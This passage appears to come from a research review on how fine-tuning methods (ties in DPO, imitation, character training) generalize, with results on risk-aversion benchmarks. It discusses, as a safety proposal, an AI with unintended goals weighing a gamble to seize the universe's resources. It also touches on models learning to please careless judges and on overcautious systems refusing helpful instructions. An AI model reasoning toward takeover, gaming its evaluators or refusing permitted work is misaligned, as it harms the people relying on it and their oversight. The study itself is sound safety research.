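| 30% ties, none informative | 91% | 82% | 77% |

Informative ties raised accuracy by 23 points when the correlation was reversed and did not lower it when the correlation stayed the same. In a separate series of runs, even making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 11 points, and making them half of the data raised it from 64% to 86%.

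The models trained with ties also had about 2,100 extra training pairs, so some of the gain could come from more training. Thornley and colleagues reply that more ordinary data did not help the neural network, and that the model trained on informative ties did better than the one trained on the same amount of data with uninformative ties.

The second reply is good evidence that the differences in irrelevant details matter, but it explains only part of the effect. Uninformative ties produced 13 of the 23 points when the correlation was reversed and nearly all of the gain when it was removed. Those points could come from the random labels, which discourage strong preferences between similar hotels, or from the extra training steps, which could help on their own if the spurious weight first rises and then falls, as in the simulation. A run with 2,100 additional ordinary pairs would show how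 much of the gain comes from the ties.

### Choosing the ties

A tie can't reduce a preference the model doesn't have. In the simplified model, the gradient of a tie's loss, averaged over the two possible labels, is

(β/2) tanh(m/2) Δ

which is zero when m is zero. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore first trained a model on ordinary pairs and measured its margin on every available tie. They then selected the ties with the largest margins in either direction and trained a new model from the beginning with those ties included.

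With 500 ties, this method reached 92.1% on a hotel task with reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for random ties. A second task used pairs of safe and unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, the collection that Janiak and colleagues used to train refusals. The safe answer usually contained more emojis than the unsafe one in training and fewer in the test, and each tie paired a safe answer with a copy that had no emojis. The model trained on selected ties reached 68.4%, and the one trained on random ties reached 59.3%. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a disposition, but even the better model got nearly a third of the pairs wrong. The test used ready-made answers, so it doesn't show how safely the model would respond to a request.

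Training on some ties increases a model's reliance on spurious features. Suppose the longer of two equally clear letters is also less formal, and the model favours it because it is longer. Training on the tie lowers the weight on length but raises the weight on formality. If formality varies much more than length among the bank's letters, the model's choices may depend more on spurious features than they did before training.

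### Mistaken ties and known shortcuts

A developer who knows that length is misleading could build pairs in which the clearer letter is also the shorter one. Thornley and colleagues accept that such pairs reduce the spurious weight more per example, but say that ties nearly match them when that weight is large. Ties come that close only if a tie shown in both orders counts as one example. At a margin of 4, a pair that opposes length lowers the margin with a strength of 0.98, ignoring the difference in clarity. A tie shown in both orders lowers it with a strength of 0.96 but uses two training examples, so its effect per example is about half as large.

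Ties stop having an effect once the spurious weight reaches zero, whereas too many opposing pairs can make the model avoid long letters. Ties can also reduce the weight on features that nobody has identified, as long as some of the tied answers happen to differ in those features. This would be useful because a developer can't list everything that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. But it remains untested, since the researchers knew the spurious features in every experiment and deliberately varied them.

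Developers also need to find answers that are equally good. Thornley and colleagues suggest letting raters declare a tie, or asking a model to change many things about an answer without changing its quality and checking the result. In the simplified model, ties still worked when small variations in the genuine features made the answers slightly unequal, but the ties weakened those features more as the variation grew.

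Training a disposition like honesty on ties is risky when the rater overlooks what matters. If a hurried reviewer doesn't notice that one of two letters hides the commission and declares a tie, the pair trains the adviser to treat disclosure as irrelevant. A reader of the post raised the related concern that a judge may see only whether an answer looks good, and the model may learn to satisfy that judge. The reader proposed having more careful judges select the ties, and the authors agreed that this would help. Ties chosen by an auditor could make the adviser rely less on whatever impresses a hurried reviewer, but not on anything that also deceives the auditor.

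### What carries over to larger models and to imitation

It is unclear how well the simplified model describes large language models. Thornley and colleagues point to evidence that language models often represent features in a roughly linear way, and suggest that a short round of fine-tuning may mostly change the weights of existing features. But they acknowledge that training could change how a model represents those features. The experiments with language models used one small model and spurious features that the researchers controlled. The correlations changed between training and test, but the type of task did not, so the experiments provide little evidence about far transfer.

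A tie also differs from the other pairs in that neither answer is bad. Marton advises teachers to vary the important feature first, and then everything else. An ordinary pair can provide the first step, and a tie provides the second. The gains from ties are therefore evidence for varying what doesn't matter, not for adding more negative examples. The random direction words in Lin and colleagues' puzzles helped imitation in a similar way.

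The theorem compares preference data with and without ties, so it gives no reason to prefer imitation. When there are only two possible answers, as in the choice between hotels, imitation has almost the same loss as DPO. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the right and wrong answers in the log-linear model, the probability of the right one is σ(s⁺ − s⁻), and the imitation loss is

−log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

A model that learned to imitate the correct hotel choices would therefore be exposed to the same misleading details.

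Imitation teaches the adviser to write longer letters only if the good letters are longer on average than the ones it already writes. The bank could prevent this by including short letters as well as long ones. Experiments on risk aversion have tested a version of tie training for imitation.

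## Risk aversion trained several ways, 2026

Experiments on risk aversion are the most direct test of this question for a single disposition. Researchers trained models by imitation, with DPO, with ties and from a written description of a character, then tested them with different stakes, resources and forms of decision. Every question had a correct answer that the researchers could calculate, and a model could miss it by being too bold or too cautious. The tests therefore measure whether a model can tell how much caution is correct, as well as how far its risk aversion generalizes.

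In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill propose risk aversion as a safeguard in case an AI system ends up with goals its developers did not intend. Suppose such a system believes it has an even chance of seizing all the universe's resources. If it wants as many resources as possible on average, people would have to offer it more than half of everything to keep it cooperative. If additional resources quickly lose their value for it, a small, reliable payment is enough. But developers can safely train it only on small gambles, so the safeguard depends on risk aversion carrying over to enormous ones. Thornley also co-authored both sets of experiments that tested whether it does.

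### A coin flip worth $38

Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), under which choices between gambles don't depend on how much the system already owns. The experiments use the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is the amount gained or lost in dollars. The correct option is the one with the highest average utility. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the average is

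−(½ · e^(−1) + ½ · 1) ≈ −0.684

A guaranteed payment of x dollars is as good as the coin flip if e^(−0.01x) = 0.684, which gives x ≈ 38. Economists call this amount the certainty equivalent. The model should choose the coin flip over a guaranteed $37 but not over a guaranteed $39.

It should still accept good bets. A 75% chance of $600 has a certainty equivalent of about $138, well above a sure $5.

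Bigger prizes soon stop adding much value. An even chance of any prize, however large, is worth at most about $69 (100 ln 2). Suppose the rebellious system in the example thinks there is a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it. It would then prefer any promised payment above about $393 (100 ln 51) to an even chance of the universe.

Too much caution brings a different danger. Thornley and MacAskill point out that an overly cautious system would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The system would make this choice if the formula used 0.1 instead of 0.01.

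### From $100 to astronomical sums

Zhang and colleagues built the RiskAverseOOD benchmark to measure transfer from small stakes to large ones. Models train on gambles with prizes of up to $100. The tests raise the stakes to millions of dollars, and then to more money than any economy contains, so the prompt describes these sums as quantities of resources.

Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in about 2% of the questions with astronomical stakes. The rate afterwards depended on the method:

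| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| Imitation (SFT) | 70% |
| Tie training | 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its parameters. In an earlier abstract, Zhang and colleagues reported somewhat lower rates for the other methods (65%, 67% and 46%) but a similar gap between imitation and DPO. They also reported that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models and better on Llama.

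All of these methods produced transfer, but even with the best one, the model took the risky option in about 30% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that this is too often for a safeguard against rebellion. They also fine-tuned a reward model, which scored risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons. The reward model only compared finished answers, so this figure is weak evidence of how a model would choose.

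Large stakes also make the correct rule simpler. In one question, the safe option offers an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and the risky one a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. Both otherwise lose $70,000. On the CARA scale, a loss of that size outweighs any possible gain, so only the probability of the loss matters. A model could therefore do well at high stakes by always picking the option less likely to lose money, without having learned the right degree of caution.

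The wording and the menu of options also stay much the same as in training, so the benchmark isolates transfer across stakes. But a real opportunity to seize power would look nothing like a menu of gambles. A reader of *Risk-averse AIs*, the proposal's page on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the assumed generalization somewhat implausible in systems with badly wrong goals. The experiments do not test this, because nobody gave the models bad goals before training them.

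### Unequal training for imitation and DPO

Imitation's lead over DPO is weak evidence against training on rejected answers, because the two methods received different amounts of training. Dhoot and colleagues, who reused the data and settings, describe 1,000 worked answers for imitation and 600 pairs for DPO. Imitation went through its data four times and DPO three times, each with 16 examples per update, so imitation got 250 updates and DPO about 113. Training another copy to imitate only the 600 preferred answers, for the same number of updates as DPO, would be a fairer comparison.

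The rejected answers were also one-sided, since none of them was overly cautious. Each preferred answer used CARA to find the best option, and each rejected answer used only the average payoff. The rule "be more cautious" therefore fits all 600 pairs, even for a model that is already cautious enough.

Tie training in these experiments uses imitation, whereas *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* adds ties as preference pairs. The researchers replaced 300 of the 1,000 questions with questions where two or three options are exactly tied for best. For example, a sure $38 and the coin flip for $100 are almost tied, although one is certain and the other offers a much larger prize. If the worked answers favour neither kind of option, they should discourage the model from choosing by certainty or prize size. On Qwen3-8B, the ties made no difference at astronomical stakes.

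### Training from a description

Dhoot and colleagues repeated imitation, tie training and DPO on four newer models and compared them with character training. For character training, they wrote a constitution, a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, had the constitution in its prompt. The copy being trained, the student, answered 960 open-ended questions without the constitution in its prompt. The questions were about uncertain decisions, such as whether to take a better-paid job with less security, and none resembled the benchmark's menus.

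For each token the student wrote, the software calculated

r = log π_student − log π_teacher

from the probabilities that the two copies gave to that token. Training made the token less likely if r was positive and more likely if it was negative. If the student gave a word a probability of 40% and the teacher gave it 10%, r would be log 4, or about 1.39, and training would discourage the word.

The method therefore needs no preference pairs, unlike the character training of Maiya and colleagues. But it is on-policy and pushes the model away from some of its own words, so its successes can't be credited to imitation alone. Each student also wrote 64,000 answers during training, far more than the 1,000 used for imitation.

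The researchers trained each model on 12 versions of the constitution. The table shows the share of safe choices at astronomical stakes. For character training, it uses the version with the best average across the three levels of stakes.

| Model | Before | SFT | Tie training | DPO | Character training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.5% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 40.5% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 11.5% | 12.0% | 38.5% | 31.0% |
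| Gemma-4-12B | 4.0% | 63.3% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5% | 33.5% | 86.5% | 3.5% | 96.5% |

DPO barely changed three of the models but did best on the larger Qwen model, so the ranking on Qwen3-8B doesn't hold in general. Ties helped a lot on the larger Gemma model and seemed to hurt on the smaller Qwen model. Each result comes from a single training run and at most 200 questions, and the software could not parse some of the smaller Qwen model's answers after imitation training.

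Where DPO had no effect, it may have failed to teach the behaviour at all, as in the pirate and refusal experiments. Testing the Gemma models on new low-stakes questions would show whether that happened here.

Character training also had very uneven effects. With the constitution in their prompts, all four models chose safely in about 85% to 88% of cases, averaged over the three levels of stakes. After training, and without the constitution, the Gemma models matched this (86% and 91%), but the Qwen models reached only 54% and 39%.

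Constitutions written as statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better on all four models than those written as procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control..."). In the simplest constitution for the larger Gemma model, switching from procedures to statements of identity raised the share of safe choices at astronomical stakes from 55% to 91%. Adding worked examples of gambles usually did not help and often made results worse.

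### Where caution should stop

A separate test measures excessive caution. Here the wrong option suits someone ten times as risk-averse as the target.

| Model | Before | SFT | Tie training | DPO | Character training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.5% | 96.4% | 74.5% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% | 57.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 78.3% | 75.8% |
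| Gemma-4-31B | 82.0% | 96.5% | 98.5% | 81.5% | 61.5% |

Imitation improved every model's score, with or without ties. The models learned to avoid excessive caution from good answers alone, although Dhoot and colleagues note that these questions most resemble the training data. DPO lowered the score by 10.5 points on the larger Qwen model, the only one in which it had substantially increased caution at high stakes. One would expect this drop from training pairs in which the rejected answer is never overly cautious, but one model is weak evidence.

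Character training lowered all four scores, even though the constitution includes a statement against turning down good bets. Stated restrictions were also less reliable than positive instructions in de la Fuente and Conmy's test with boxed answers.

### Computing time, lives and other people's money

The benchmark also replaces the model's own money with GPU-hours (computing time on graphics processors), lives saved, or a user's money. Zhang and colleagues report partial transfer to all three. The figures below are averages of Dhoot and colleagues' results for the four newer models, again with the best constitution for each.

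| Resource at stake | Before | SFT | Tie training | DPO | Character training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 27% | 48% | 53% | 33% | 63% |
| Lives saved | 25% | 36% | 37% | 29% | 27% |
| A user's money | 31% | 56% | 65% | 34% | 45% |

On average, imitation carried over better than DPO to all three resources, but again not on every model. On Gemma-4-12B, imitation reached 74%, 52% and 73% on them, compared with 18%, 17% and 22% for DPO. On Qwen3.8-27B, DPO led with 39%, 40% and 46%, while imitation stayed below 30% on all three.

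A higher score is not always better, because the benchmark counts the cautious choice as correct no matter whose money is at stake. Under the constitution, the model's caution applies to its own resources, and it should follow a user's wishes about risk. A character-trained model that gambles with a user's money when the expected return is high may be applying this distinction correctly. The larger Gemma model fits that description, making the cautious choice 81% of the time for GPU-hours and 26% of the time for a user's money.

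Caution about lives is also debatable. Thornley and MacAskill warn that a system strongly averse to risks to human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly, because following it would slightly raise the chance of a terrible outcome. A test in which the user states a preference, such as for the highest average return, would distinguish overgeneralized caution from proper respect for the user's wishes.

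### When the menu disappears

Dhoot and colleagues tested transfer across formats by changing the form of the decision in five ways. Four of the new formats tested caution. In these, the model had to make the choice within a larger piece of work, act through a software tool, interpret probabilities given in words instead of numbers, or decide what share of a budget to gamble instead of choosing from a menu. In the fifth, the favourable gamble was always correct. None of the models had trained on these formats.

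| Model and type of test | Before | SFT | Tie training | DPO | Character training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, caution | 55% | 55% | 57% | 52% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, good gambles | 100% | 86% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, caution | 28% | 46% | 50% | 49% | 95% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, good gambles | 100% | 100% | 81% | 92% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-12B, caution | 47% | 85% | 83% | 46% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-12B, good gambles | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
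| Gemma-4-31B, caution | 53% | 63% | 83% | 51% | 75% |
| Gemma-4-31B, good gambles | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

On both Qwen models, character training did far better than the other methods on the caution tests, and the trained models still accepted nearly all the good gambles. This is surprising because the same models had improved much less on the benchmark's own menus. On both Gemma models, tie training did better than character training, and on the smaller one, plain imitation did too. DPO did worse than character training on every model and improved on the untrained model only for the larger Qwen.

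After character training, the larger Gemma model made the cautious choice every time in three of the formats, but it also rejected every good gamble and put none of the budget at risk. It had generalized its caution without learning when caution applies, which is why caution scores alone are not enough. The same model accepted the good gambles when the constitution was in its prompt, so the failure arose in training.

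On the budget task, models trained on menus showed a different weakness, often falling back on the short answer format they had learned. After imitation training, the larger Qwen model typically wrote about nine tokens and gambled the whole budget, although the correct share to gamble was usually around 13%. The smaller Qwen model did the same.

DPO's best result on this task, 73% on the smaller Qwen model, is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "50%" would get full marks. The scoring assigns each answer to the nearest of three shares: the correct one, which ranged from 8% to 69%, an overly cautious one, and the whole budget. The DPO model's answers were typically five tokens long, with a median share of 50%, while the character-trained version worked through long calculations and had a median of 16%.

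Two features of the setup favoured character training. It had 12 attempts per model, and the researchers kept the one that did best on the menus, while the other methods had one run each. The Qwen models trained on menus also learned with a prompt that explained the task and a separate reasoning section for their calculations, and the format tests removed both. The Gemma models trained without either, so they faced a smaller change. This may partly explain why imitation transferred so much better on Gemma, and it means the poor results on Qwen don't show how far a disposition learned by imitation can generalise.

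Models trained by imitation also used the answer format from their training where it didn't fit. When the researchers gave the Gemma models multiple-choice questions about topics such as power and survival, those trained by imitation, with or without ties, often began a worked calculation and ran out of space before choosing an answer.

### A preference for immediate rewards

As a side effect, character training consistently made the models more likely to prefer an immediate reward, although the constitution doesn't mention timing. Averaged over the 12 constitutions, this preference rose from 55% to 68% on the smaller Qwen model, from 33% to 72% on the larger one, and from 25% to 43% and from 7% to 26% on the two Gemma models.

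The content of the constitution explains only part of this increase. As a control, the researchers trained the same models on the character of a friendly mineral curator, with no statements about risk. This alone produced about half of the increase on the Qwen models. It had little effect on Gemma, so the description of a risk-averse character was probably responsible for the increase on that model. DPO changed the preference by at most about 5 points, but it had also hardly changed the target behaviour on most of the models.

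Impatience matters for the original proposal because cooperative systems would receive wages over time. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that about 10 cents a day would be enough for a system that discounts future payments by 10% a year, and about 54 cents a day for one that discounts them by 50%. The offer would still be cheap, but developers would have to measure the system's impatience as well as its caution before relying on the offer.
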